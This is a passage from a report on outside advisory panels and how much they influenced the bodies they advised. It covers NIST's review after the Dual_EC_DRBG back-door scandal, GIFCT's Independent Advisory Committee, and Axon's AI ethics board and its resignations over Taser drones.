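In their 2007 presentation *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that there is always a number e for which eQ = P. Someone who knows e can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and multiply each resulting point by e. The right guess gives e × rQ = rP, which reveals the next state. According to Project Bullrun's web page *Dual EC DRBG*, 32 bytes of output are enough to predict what the generator will produce next.

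Nobody can feasibly calculate e from P and Q alone, but whoever supplies the two points can pick e first and use it to derive one point from the other. NSA supplied both points, and the standard did not explain where Q came from.

### Nine years of warnings

NIST had reason to worry about the constants before it published them. In October 2004 a NIST employee asked where they came from and learned that NSA had told people not to talk about it. By 2005 members of X9, a financial-industry standards committee where NIST and NSA were drafting a parallel standard, knew that the constants could hide a back door.

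Early in 2006 researchers found another fault, a slight bias in the random-number generator's output. Discarding more of the output bits would have fixed the bias and also made the back door impractical to use. NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft gave their presentation at a major cryptography conference in August 2007. In November, Schneier (2007) explained the problem to a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the method.

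NIST had already compromised by including in the standard a way for users to generate their own constants, but it recommended the original ones and would only certify products that included them. Nobody seems ever to have used the alternative, according to *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, a January 2015 talk by NIST's John Kelsey. NSA argued that its constants should be kept because devices already in use needed certification. This was a weak argument, because two devices can communicate without using the same random-number generator.

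In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) recounts a Reuters report of a $10 million deal between NSA and RSA Security, under which the company's software toolkit would use Dual_EC_DRBG unless customers chose another generator. Bloomberg reported that hackers linked to China had changed the constants in Juniper's network equipment in 2012, which gave someone other than NSA a way in.

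### Seven visitors, seven reports

NIST already had a standing external advisory panel, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which it describes as its primary one. In February 2014, NIST's director asked this committee to form a temporary panel of technical experts, the Committee of Visitors.

The seven visitors were Vint Cerf of Google, Edward Felten of Princeton, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, Bart Preneel of KU Leuven, Ellen Richey of Visa, Ron Rivest of MIT and Fran Schrotter of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Preneel and Rivest were leading cryptographers, while Lipner and Richey wrote that they were not cryptographers. ANSI accredits X9, the committee that had worked on Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST took it up, which was an awkward tie for Schrotter because she was judging how the method was approved.

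NIST asked the visitors to review its process for developing cryptographic standards and to say where particular standards had departed from its principles. The review did not cover NSA's processes. The visitors held two conference calls and a one-day meeting on 29 May, which NSA did not attend. They could spot-check any standard, and had a briefing book that summarised 24 of them.

Members of the standing committee counted as special government employees, so NIST could show them source documents. The visitors had to wait until lawyers had cleared the same files for release, and the NSA was reviewing its own correspondence with NIST. On 10 June NIST gave the visitors five large archives of emails, meeting notes and other material, according to its page of review documents. Five of the seven visitors' reports are dated before then.

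The visitors' accounts of their access differ. Cerf wrote that they had "completely open access" to any documentation they requested. Preneel wrote that he had seen no source documents, and that without them he could not decide whether NIST had been complicit or merely negligent. By all accounts, NIST's staff were unusually frank, but the visitors had to judge NIST mostly from presentations its staff had prepared.

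Federal law on advisory committees barred the visitors from writing a joint report, so each wrote separately. The standing committee drew on all seven reports for its own recommendations, and published these together with the individual reports in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). The rule probably made the advice more useful to outsiders, because they could see where the visitors disagreed. Rivest wanted NIST to stop specifying particular elliptic curves for digital signatures, in case those hid a back door too. Felten wanted a new set of curves generated in public, while Preneel wrote that most experts did not believe the existing curves had a back door.

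The standing committee adopted its report at a 40-minute meeting on 14 July 2014, with two reporters listening, according to the *Minutes of the July 14, 2014, Meeting* (2014). The committee asked NIST to report back on all the recommendations, including those of individual visitors.

### Too much trust and too few cryptographers

Felten's report is the clearest on what went wrong. He thought it "highly likely" that NSA had built a back door, and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. In his view NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment". It had no elliptic-curve specialists on staff, so it deferred to NSA, which had many and had a reason to want weak standards.

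He also passed on a remark by a NIST staff member that NIST had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to approve a method that could have one. To get good evidence on the first question, NIST would have needed NSA to disclose how it chose the points. It could have settled the second from public information in 2006.

NIST's staff had already reached similar conclusions. They told the visitors that they had relied on NSA's expertise and kept poor records, that the small group editing the standard had dismissed outside criticism, and that a member of the group had championed the method. The visitors mostly agreed, though Richey cautioned that their review was too shallow for them to be certain.

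The reviewers mainly proposed more staff. Kostyuk and Landau say NIST had just four cryptographers when it approved the method. Rivest suggested at least two for every standard, or about 40 to start with. He also wanted NIST to put all its communication with NSA about standards in writing and make it public, and to ask NSA whether it knew of weaknesses in any other standard. The standing committee's recommendations were milder. It said NIST could seek NSA's advice but must be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted", and should increase its technical staff.

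### Before and after the report

NIST abandoned Dual_EC_DRBG without waiting for the panel. Days after the first news stories, NIST (2013) strongly recommended that people stop using it. The following April, NIST (2014) announced a draft standard without it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | NIST advises against using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopens the standard for comment |
| February 2014 | NIST publishes draft principles for developing standards, and its director asks for the outside review |
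| 21 April 2014 | NIST publishes a draft standard without Dual_EC_DRBG |
| 30 April 2014 | The Committee of Visitors meets for the first time |
| 14 July 2014 | **The standing committee adopts its report** |
| November 2014 | NIST publishes a second draft, also without the method |
| Early 2015 | NIST replies to the recommendations and reports $6 million more for cryptography-related work |
| By August 2015 | NIST publishes the final standard without the method |
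| 2016 | NIST publishes its revised development process |
| 2019 | NIST has more than three times as many cryptographers as when it approved the method |

NIST published the draft that removed the method nine days before the visitors first met. In its history of the standard, NIST cited its own review of the algorithm and comments showing that the public had lost confidence in it. NIST acknowledged that new constants might have solved the problem but chose not to try them. On 6 June, Felten also recommended removing the method. The text was not yet final, so the panel might have helped to keep the method out, but nobody seems to have been pressing to put it back.

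NIST's reply to the standing committee lists Felten's advice as one of the recommendations and gives the April removal as the response, although NIST had announced that decision more than six weeks before he gave the advice. A reader who counted accepted recommendations would therefore credit the panel with the removal.

There is a stronger case that the panel influenced the process reforms. NIST's February 2014 draft was mostly general principles, and Richey criticised it for not indicating that anything had gone wrong or changed. In the next draft, NIST set out seven steps in the life of a standard, from identifying a need to retiring it, and promised to publish all comments unless the law prevented it. NIST also added an appeals procedure, limited to whether it had followed its own process. Schrotter had recommended that NIST spell out any right of appeal. Preneel had wanted usability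 among the principles, and NIST added it.

Even in this case, the panel was only one influence on the reforms. In the public consultation on the February draft, outside groups had already asked for a fuller account of NSA's role in standards. At the May meeting, before any of the visitors had reported, NIST told them that it now required documents to acknowledge all of NSA's contributions. Felten thought his recommendations were "generally consistent with what NIST is already planning to do". Most plausibly, the scandal made NIST want reforms, and the visitors made those reforms more specific and harder to drop.

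NIST also rejected some advice and gave reasons. Felten had asked it to consider reopening its approval of two NSA-designed methods for encrypting keys, because they lacked a public security analysis. NIST replied that cryptographers had analysed them well and that the one known attack was highly impractical.

The staffing increase is the hardest change to attribute. In 2004 another standing panel, the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, published *The Case for Adequate Funding*, a report on the NIST division responsible for cryptography. Landau, who later co-wrote the study of the affair, was a member. Two years later NIST still had only four cryptographers. The 2014 panel gave much the same advice, and this time funding followed within months. The advice probably helped NIST justify the spending, but the main difference between 2004 and 2014 was the scandal. NIST had also already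 begun recruiting, since Felten understood in June 2014 that it had an elliptic-curve expert on staff.

### What lasted to 2026

The removal of Dual_EC_DRBG has lasted. NIST kept the other three methods in the final standard, which Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) summarised that August. NIST's history page, updated in February 2026, lists no reinstatement of Dual_EC_DRBG.

In December 2026 NIST's website still had the visitors' briefing book, the presentation slides and the archives of internal emails, so anyone can check the panel's conclusions against evidence that most of its members did not have when they wrote.

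Kostyuk and Landau describe two important rules in NIST's 2016 process. NIST accepts contributions to proposed standards only in writing, and it names any agency that helps to design one. The two researchers also found that the international research community had largely kept its trust in NIST, which went on to lead work on encryption that can resist quantum computers. But their article dates from 2022, and their count of NIST's cryptographers ends in 2019. By then the number had more than tripled from four to at least 13, about a third of Rivest's starting target.

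Kelsey told the 2015 conference that the process changes might help prevent another Dual_EC_DRBG but were mostly not enough by themselves. He put more weight on NIST's culture, expertise and dealings with NSA. Requiring NSA to comment in writing does little if nobody at NIST can tell whether the comments are sound.

### What a standing panel could have done in 2007

Preneel proposed a standing scientific board that would review NIST's major technical decisions and publish its advice. Had such a board existed in 2007, it could have asked who chose P and Q and, without having to prove that NSA had a back door, recommended dropping the method unless NIST could show that nobody held the secret number. Felten described a simple fix, in which NIST would choose new points at random in a public ceremony.

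NIST might still have refused, because outsiders had already told it the substance of this and it kept the method anyway. But a board would have added a formal recommendation, and if NIST had a duty to respond, it would have had to defend its decision in writing. Giving "NSA told us not to talk about it" as the published reason would have been embarrassing. That pressure seems more likely to have changed NIST's decision than another technical paper, although NSA could have pressed NIST just as hard to keep the method.

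A board could also have failed as the standard's editors did, by trusting NSA's greater expertise. Lipner saw a practical difficulty too. He thought that NIST would, in fairness, have to exclude board members from its open competitions to design new standards, and that good cryptographers may prefer competing to serving on the board.

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology existed in 2007 but was poorly placed to act. It advised on NIST's work as a whole, and the four members it assigned to review cryptography in 2014 came from Qualcomm, Intel, Lockheed Martin and academic life sciences. They needed the visitors to supply the technical judgement. The committee took up the subject because NIST's director asked it to, and such a request was unlikely in 2007 because NIST thought it had dealt with the problem.

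Preneel and Lipner each proposed a way to fill this gap, with Lipner suggesting an international panel of researchers. In its 2015 reply, NIST promised more guest researchers, more outside research and closer work with academics, but did not mention either proposal.

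## The advisory committee of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a consortium through which technology companies help each other find terrorist material on their services. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, and a board of member companies runs it. Since 2020, an Independent Advisory Committee of governments, international bodies and people from civil society has advised the board. The board must respond formally to the committee's advice. NIST had no such obligation when outsiders warned it about Dual_EC_DRBG, so GIFCT is a good case for studying how much the obligation matters.

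GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of "hashes", strings of characters that work as digital fingerprints for files. When a company identifies a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database, and other companies can then look for the same material on their own services without receiving the video. Each company decides what to do about a match. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database holds about 2.4 million hashes. GIFCT also coordinates companies' responses when an attack has an online component, which it did 14 times in 2025.

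In March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 Muslims at prayer in Christchurch, New Zealand. That September GIFCT's founders announced that it would become an independent non-profit with its own staff (GIFCT, *About*). According to HSToday's *Facebook Microsoft Twitter YouTube Overhaul Counterterrorism Efforts for Christchurch Call*, the plan included an independent committee to oversee GIFCT's governance. The committee that GIFCT created had a weaker role, which its interim terms of reference defined as providing guidance and assessing progress (GIFCT, 2021).

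### Who sits on the committee and how it speaks

GIFCT's current terms of reference set the committee's membership at six to eight governments, two or three international bodies and 12 to 15 members from civil society. At least 60% of members must be non-governmental. The GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) lists ten civil society members, eight governments and two international organisations. This membership meets the 60% minimum only if the international organisations count as non-governmental.

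The members elect a chair, who cannot represent a government or a member company. The chair sits on GIFCT's board without a vote, much like SSAC's liaison on ICANN's board. The first chair was Bjørn Ihler, whom GIFCT (2020) introduced as a survivor of the 2011 attack on the Norwegian island of Utøya.

The committee picks its own new members, and the board then endorses them. That gives the companies less control over their advisers than the FDA has over its committees. But GIFCT pays the chair as a contractor and employs the committee's secretariat, which the chair helps to manage. Members are not normally supposed to seek funding from GIFCT.

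The board must give the committee a formal response and "structured feedback" on its recommendations, but it can refuse them. The committee wrote in its 2024 report that the board and GIFCT have "the prerogative to ignore advice" as long as they tell the committee why. The terms of reference only require a response and do not mention reasons.

Members have little freedom to pursue a disagreement outside the committee. Official advice goes to the board as a single position, through the chair or the secretariat. A member who wants to approach GIFCT's executive director or the board's chair individually should do so in writing and copy the committee's chair. People may use what they hear in meetings but may not reveal who said it. The committee can expel a member whose conduct damages GIFCT's reputation if two thirds of the members agree, but the board cannot do so alone.

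The terms do not give the committee a right to publish its advice. In August 2026 GIFCT's *Governance* page linked to two of the committee's annual reports, for 2023 and 2024, and to one reply from the board. It did not link to the committee's separate 2022 reports on working groups and on membership. Most of the public evidence on the committee's influence therefore comes from its own annual reports and the companies' reply.

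### The committee's complaints in 2023

The GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee published its first formal annual report in September 2023, three years after it started work. The *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023) covers the year to July 2023. It praises GIFCT's mission and transparency reporting and says relations with the board were improving, but much of it describes the committee being ignored.

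The clearest example is the choice of a new executive director, probably GIFCT's most important appointment. The committee repeatedly asked for a say, but the board did not consult it. The board also left the committee out of some decisions about which companies could join. GIFCT did ask for the committee's views on the annual summit in 2022 and 2023, but the committee said the design never incorporated its advice.

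The board's requests for advice were sometimes unclear or left too little time for a considered answer. GIFCT quickly acknowledged the advice in general terms, but the committee often could not tell which advice the board had accepted or what it had done with it. The committee admitted that its own advice had sometimes been late.

Many members became discouraged. Some left, and the committee removed others who had stopped taking part, leaving several seats empty. Civil society members had less time to give than government officials, and the committee noted that they tended to lose motivation when the board was slow to respond or unclear about how it used their advice. Governments kept contributing. The board's slow or unclear responses may therefore have given governments more influence on the committee, because the members most likely to stop taking part were the ones meant to balance them.

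Having the chair attend board meetings did not solve the problem. The committee asked that the chair be able to share more about the board's decisions with the other members, which suggests that the chair was learning things the others could not.

GIFCT did sometimes act on the committee's advice. In 2022 the committee sent GIFCT a report on its yearly working groups, in which companies, officials and researchers study a topic together. GIFCT replied formally and carried out several of the recommendations over the following months. This is the best-supported success in the committee's own account, and it concerned how to run discussion groups, the kind of narrow decision that Weiss had in mind.

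The committee wanted the board and GIFCT to reply in writing to each set of recommendations, explaining which they would adopt and how, and which they would refuse and why. It also wanted monthly progress updates. Together, the replies and updates would have come close to a recommendation register.

### The board's reply

The board replied in a letter that GIFCT published. Neil Potts of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Courtney Gregoire of Microsoft signed it as the board's chairs for 2023 and 2024. They agreed with the committee on most subjects but committed to little. They said they would "consider" including a section on future challenges in GIFCT's transparency reports, and they supported a more diverse membership as long as new companies met GIFCT's standards.

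They referred to the new executive director several times but did not mention the complaint about the executive director or address the request for itemised written replies. They cited the chair's presence at board meetings as the way to keep the committee informed, though the committee had just described that arrangement as inadequate.

Potts and Gregoire seem to have misread the advice on one point. The committee had written that academics and civil society were taking more part in the working groups, while company representatives were sometimes absent or silent. The board met its duty to respond, but its letter acknowledged a need for better attendance, "particularly from academia and civil society members". The advice may still have reached GIFCT by another route, since the committee reported more participation by companies in 2024.

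The committee grew worried that some platforms were cutting the teams that deal with harmful content, and that some members were not meeting their basic commitment to address terrorist material. It wanted GIFCT to assess companies' capacity and progress. The board replied that the committee was "not a scrutiny body for members" and that companies did not have to engage with it.

GIFCT's documents are inconsistent on this point. *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee*, its 2025 call for new committee members, includes among the committee's duties evaluating whether member companies fulfil their commitments. It also names Twitter as a board company, which was out of date by then, so GIFCT may have reused an old text.

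### From 31 recommendations to three priorities

In its next report, delivered in March 2025, the committee looked back at the 31 recommendations it had made for 2024 and commended GIFCT for progress on many of them, such as reviewing its funding model and using its incident response system outside the United States. It did not go through the recommendations one by one, so outsiders cannot calculate even an agreement rate.

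For 2025 the committee cut its programme to three priorities: attracting more companies and a wider range of them, improving GIFCT's tools, and spotting new threats. The committee itself would do most of the tasks listed under these priorities, such as briefing GIFCT on threats every quarter, advising on new products and naming the companies GIFCT should try hardest to recruit.

This is close to what the board had asked for in its letter, which encouraged the committee to concentrate on the threat landscape and invited it to suggest specific companies. In 2023 the committee had said its mission included holding the board and GIFCT to account. In 2025 it promised to keep its independence while playing "a more active role in the delivery of outcomes". In this period the board's effect on the committee's work is easier to see than the committee's effect on the board's.

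There are more generous explanations. GIFCT spent about $3.2 million in 2025, and 31 requests were a lot for an organisation of that size. The committee said it wanted to build trust and match its work to GIFCT's plan for 2025 to 2027. According to GIFCT's *2025* (2025), a review of the year, the committee contributed to that plan before the board adopted it in mid-2024. A panel that concentrates on a few subjects the board wants to hear about may get more done, but it gives up some of its ability to press on subjects the board does not want to discuss, such as the conduct of its own members.

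### More companies, but not the ones the committee wanted

In September 2022 the committee sent GIFCT a full report on expanding its membership. GIFCT's detailed response supported most of the recommendations, and the number of companies grew:

| Date | Member companies |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | 18 |
| June 2023 | 24 |
| End of 2024 | 32 |
| End of 2025 | 39 |
| November 2026 | 44 |

GIFCT had its own reasons to grow, so the committee may be less effective than these figures alone suggest. Each new company can add hashes to the database and use those already in it, and since 2025 members have also had to pay dues. The board would very probably have wanted more companies even without the committee's advice.

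The committee's more distinctive advice was to recruit smaller platforms, platforms where extremists were most active, gaming services, and companies from outside North America and Europe. In 2023 it judged that the six new members had not significantly improved diversity in these respects. It made the same criticism about 2024, adding that many member companies were subsidiaries and that the new members did not include platforms with high levels of terrorist content.

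The seven companies that joined in 2025 fit the advice somewhat better. They included the gaming platform Roblox and a new social platform called 4D Hype. The other five, Anthropic, TikTok, Snap, SoundCloud and GitHub, were well established, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, one of GIFCT's founders. The committee had by then promised to name companies for GIFCT to approach, but the public record does not show whether it had suggested any of the seven.

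The riskiest platforms are hard to recruit for reasons outside the committee's control. To join the forum, a company must ban terrorist activity in its rules, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to respecting human rights. A platform that attracts extremists because it does very little moderation has no obvious reason to do any of this, and the committee recognised that many such platforms may not want to join.

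Smaller companies often lack the staff and money to meet the membership requirements. The committee suggested tiered membership, so that a company could join before meeting all of them. In its reply, the board stressed keeping standards high and did not mention tiers. GIFCT instead gave applicants more help, launching an in-house advisory programme in 2025 that takes them through the requirements. Six platforms made public human rights commitments while working with the programme. The committee welcomed the change, having earlier blamed the slow pace partly on the outside partners who handled applications. The new dues may make membership harder for the smallest companies, depending on how GIFCT sets them.

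### Seats on the board

The committee's other main request was that the founders share control. In 2023, only the four founding companies sat on the board. The committee argued that small platforms face different problems from large ones and asked the board to add a smaller company by mid-2024.

As the committee pointed out, the board's bylaws already called for additional members. Outside consultants had also recommended a larger board in a human rights assessment that GIFCT commissioned in 2021. The committee added a deadline because it feared that the expansion would be delayed without one. The board did not mention the deadline in its reply.

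In 2024 the board revised its bylaws to allow, according to the committee, five to seven members, including at least one small platform. But the board first shrank that year when X (formerly Twitter) gave up its seat, leaving Meta, Microsoft and YouTube in charge.

In December 2025, the members elected the first outsiders to the board, Discord and Twitch, to serve for 2026. The election came about 18 months after the committee's deadline and more than four years after the assessment. In its announcement, GIFCT (2025) called the larger board a key recommendation of the assessment, "echoing the advice" of the committee.

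The order of events makes it hard to give the committee much credit. The board already had the rule and the consultants' recommendation but did not revise the bylaws until 2024. The committee may have helped revive the subject, since the revision came within about 15 months of its report and the two chairs were meeting often by then. At most, it probably sped up a change the board had already accepted in principle. Discord and Twitch, which belongs to Amazon, are also far larger than the struggling platforms the committee had described.

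The founders still hold three of the five board seats. GIFCT (2026) reported in November that the board was opening one more elected seat. If the founders keep the same three seats, they will hold half the board and, with one vote per seat, could no longer outvote the elected companies. That would be a bigger change than any the committee obtained in its first five years.

X left GIFCT in 2025, saying it wanted to focus on its own safety work. The committee's 2023 warning about platforms that had cut their safety teams did not name any company, and its 2024 report mentions X only in noting that the board had shrunk. The departure still shows why a consortium's board might be reluctant to let outsiders judge its members. Companies join voluntarily and some provide most of the funding, so a company that dislikes scrutiny can leave and withdraw its money and its hashes. ICANN, by comparison,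 can impose its advisers' recommendations through contracts that companies need to stay in business.

### The groups that refused to join

Some of the people best placed to challenge GIFCT never joined the committee. In February 2020, 18 human rights and civil liberties organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to the founding companies to explain why they would not apply. The Center for Democracy & Technology published the letter that July, along with a second one (CDT, 2020).

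They objected mainly to having governments on the committee. They expected officials to press companies to remove lawful speech under the companies' own rules, which would let governments censor people without going through a court. They also doubted that they could speak freely, because some of them might receive money or face reprisals from governments on the committee.

The groups were just as worried about the hash database. No outsider could check what the hashes stood for. Small companies without enough staff to review each match might remove all matches automatically, including journalism and videos that could serve as evidence of war crimes. The groups had also seen no sign that GIFCT looked beyond what it considered Islamist extremism, even though it had gained prominence after a massacre of Muslims.

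The groups asked for a public, independent assessment of human rights risks, with a plan to reduce them. They also asked for an outside audit of the content behind the hashes and more public information about GIFCT's practices.

GIFCT's interim executive director replied privately on 3 April, but the groups found that the reply did not address their concerns. In July, 16 organisations wrote to the new executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, that joining would "create the perception of input" without dealing with the substance. They had decided to stay off the committee so that their names would not lend GIFCT legitimacy. Some still planned to join the working groups, where they could contribute expertise without endorsing the committee.

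By their own account, their absence left a committee "composed almost entirely of government officials and academics", which was then responsible for checking that GIFCT's work respected human rights. The committee's 2023 report supports part of their fear, since civil society members were struggling to be heard while governments stayed active. It does not show governments using the committee to get lawful speech removed.

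The later debate about the database is harder to interpret. In its 2024 report, the committee suggested that GIFCT consider looking beyond the United Nations' terrorist lists when deciding what the database should cover, and consult human rights groups about it. The UN's lists consist mostly of Islamist groups and people linked to them, so a wider scope could address the complaint about bias, but it would also make the database larger, which the groups had warned against.

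GIFCT met the first of their demands, at least in part. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility carried out the human rights assessment in 2021, and GIFCT published it. GIFCT then adopted a human rights policy, and it requires member companies to commit publicly to the UN's principles on business and human rights. In its own accounts, GIFCT credits this assessment more than any other advice it has received. The refusal may not have caused the assessment, because GIFCT says it was already consulting widely on human rights in 2020. But the groups, writing from outside the committee, did ask for an assessment the year before GIFCT got one.

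The demand for an audit seems to have had less success. The human rights chapter of GIFCT's report on 2025 describes training sessions, a booklet and meetings with UN officials, but not an outside review of the content behind the hashes. Business for Social Responsibility reviewed five companies' human rights commitments that year, but GIFCT's own staff were to take over these reviews from 2026. They know the companies better and can help them improve, but they also have a target for new members, which gives them more reason than an outside reviewer to be lenient.

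### A new council in 2026

In October 2025 the committee's vice-chair, Jonathan Russell, became its chair. He had previously worked on terrorism prevention in Meta's safety policy team (GIFCT, 2025). This background may help him judge what companies can realistically do, but it also meant that when Meta chaired GIFCT's board in 2026, a former Meta employee led the panel advising that board.

GIFCT said in *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) that it had created a stronger staff role for managing relations with outside stakeholders, to encourage regular exchanges. This could help with the slow and unclear communication the committee had complained about.

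GIFCT now appears to be phasing out the committee. On 18 November 2026 it announced a new Independent Advisory Council. The next day, in its account of that year's members' meeting, it described a move towards a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model" of outside advice. A council of specialists might answer questions faster than a committee of 20 governments, institutions and campaigners that needed a 60% quorum to meet. "Integrated" could mean that the council will see plans early enough to affect them, which the old committee rarely did, but it could also mean that the council will work more like part of the staff. Much will depend on whether the council's chair still has a place on the board and the board still has a duty to respond.

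## Axon's AI ethics board

Axon Enterprise, based in Arizona, makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon that about 94% of US police agencies issue to their officers. It is also the dominant American supplier of police body cameras and sells the software that stores their footage. In April 2018 it set up an AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board to advise it on products that use artificial intelligence. Unlike GIFCT's advisers, who dealt with a board of several companies, Axon's dealt with one company and, on the biggest questions, with its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith. He accepted the panel's best-known advice in 2019 and ignored the panel in 2022.

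### The board's terms

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members, with backgrounds in law, computer science, privacy, civil liberties and policing. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others. Each member could take $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two meetings a year. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University, to help staff the board. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later became its chair.

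Axon made several written commitments to the board. The most important was to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns. The board could not approve or veto products, and Axon did not have to act on its ideas. The board published reports, and Axon had promised one or two a year, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI-focused ethics board*.

Board members signed non-disclosure agreements that let them discuss a technology once Axon had made it public. If Axon dropped a product before then, they had to keep what they knew confidential. The board's public record may therefore understate its influence, because it leaves out any products the board persuaded Axon to abandon before making them public.

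Those agreements put off some of the people Axon most wanted, and most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates it invited declined. In April 2018 a coalition that included the ACLU and the NAACP wrote to the new board that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it gave a central role to people from heavily policed communities. The board agreed that its membership was not diverse enough and kept recruiting.

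Google's attempt to set up a panel ended much faster. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI and other new technologies. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter demanding the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said he would not serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met or given any advice. Google's critics were probably much harder to ignore than Axon's because they worked for the company, while Axon could carry on without its outside critics.

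### Face recognition in 2019

A body camera with face recognition could check everyone an officer meets against a police list. NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) reported that Axon was turning to software subscriptions because cameras were getting cheaper, and that face recognition could help it sell those subscriptions.

The board questioned Axon's engineers and worked through three uses it expected to be less controversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting the few people on a local "most wanted" list. Even these proved difficult. Members did not know how often drivers forget their licences, and noted that most open arrest warrants are for minor offences.

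In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It would reconsider only if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. It also said no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. It asked Axon to commit to not developing any face-matching products, whether for its cameras or its evidence software.

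Smith's answer was narrower. He said in a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*, a short history of the panel, describes a broader promise not to develop face-matching products, given the state of the technology, but Smith's wording left more room for research.

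The board's influence on this decision is easy to overrate. Smith had already told investors in August 2018 that face recognition was not accurate enough for body cameras, as Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* reported. By the time of the board's report, Axon said that none of its staff were building face matching into a product. The board first met before Smith's remark and may have shaped his view, but there is no record of what he thought earlier. Most likely the board turned his view that the technology was not ready into a public commitment that would be embarrassing to drop.

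A smaller decision is better evidence that the board changed what Axon did, because Axon withdrew something it had already built. Axon Citizen, a service that lets the public send evidence to the police, had a new feature for collecting material from social media and web pages. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that Axon disconnected the feature in response to board members' concerns about privacy, faked videos and over-policing. The Policing Project had an interest in the board looking effective.

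### Taser drones in 2022

In 2021 Axon told the board that it was planning Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) describes the year of work that followed. The board considered only its use against armed people whom police could not safely approach. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers in that situation often fire guns instead.

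The board designed a trial in which a human would make every decision to fire, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first. Axon would have to be able to disable the weapon if a police force misused it. All but one member wanted local lawmakers to authorise the trial.

Axon also agreed to pay for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force. The evidence was mixed. One study found that Chicago officers used force 10% more often after they got Tasers, with no matching drop in their use of guns.

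In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against running even this trial. The four in favour thought a test in a few cities was worth the risk, because US police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The eight against doubted that the safeguards would work. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed from one often find work at another.

On 24 May a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings and place them, along with surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places. The board had never evaluated this use, and it had not yet explained its vote to the company. Axon told members about the plan shortly before the announcement, and they objected strongly. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without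 consulting them (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

The board was only advisory, so Axon was entitled to reject its vote, but the company broke its promise to consult the board on products like this. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), they accused the company of bypassing its commitment to consult them. Eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had supported it and must have objected instead to the new plan or to how Axon had gone about it.

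Axon paused the project the same week.

### Why the two decisions went differently

| | Face recognition, 2019 | Taser drones, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Board's advice | Do not put it on body cameras yet | Do not run even a limited trial |
| Agreement within the board | All members backed the report | 8–4 |
| Smith's earlier position | Not accurate enough yet | Had promoted the idea in a 2019 book |
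| State of the product | No staff building it | In development, with no product on sale |
| Outside pressure | Civil rights groups opposed it | A school shooting, then a backlash against the plan |
| Axon's first response | Agreed not to sell it for now | Announced a much broader plan |

The most important difference seems to be Smith's own commitment to the drone. In his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, he had imagined a Taser drone stopping a gunman at a daycare centre. He told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead because the drone could save lives (*Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, MPR News, 2022). He already had doubts about face recognition when the board advised against it.

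Commercial interest is a weaker explanation. Face recognition could have brought in regular income from police forces that already used Axon's cameras, while Taser drones had no customers. If money had decided both questions, Axon should have found the 2019 advice harder to accept than the advice on drones. However, cameras that misidentified people could also have hurt Axon's main business, so it had a commercial reason to accept the 2019 advice too.

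Early access does not explain the difference either, because the board had about a year for each question. The pace changed in 2022, when Smith announced his plan nine days after the Uvalde shooting, while the board was still starting to write its public report. The board's split vote may have made its advice easier to dismiss, just as the FDA more often goes against its committees when they are divided. But Smith's plan went well beyond the trial that the four members in the minority had supported.

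Public attention encouraged caution in 2019. In 2022 it first gave Smith a reason to act, then a reason to stop. With only two decisions that differ in several ways, it is impossible to say precisely how much each difference mattered.

### What the resignations achieved

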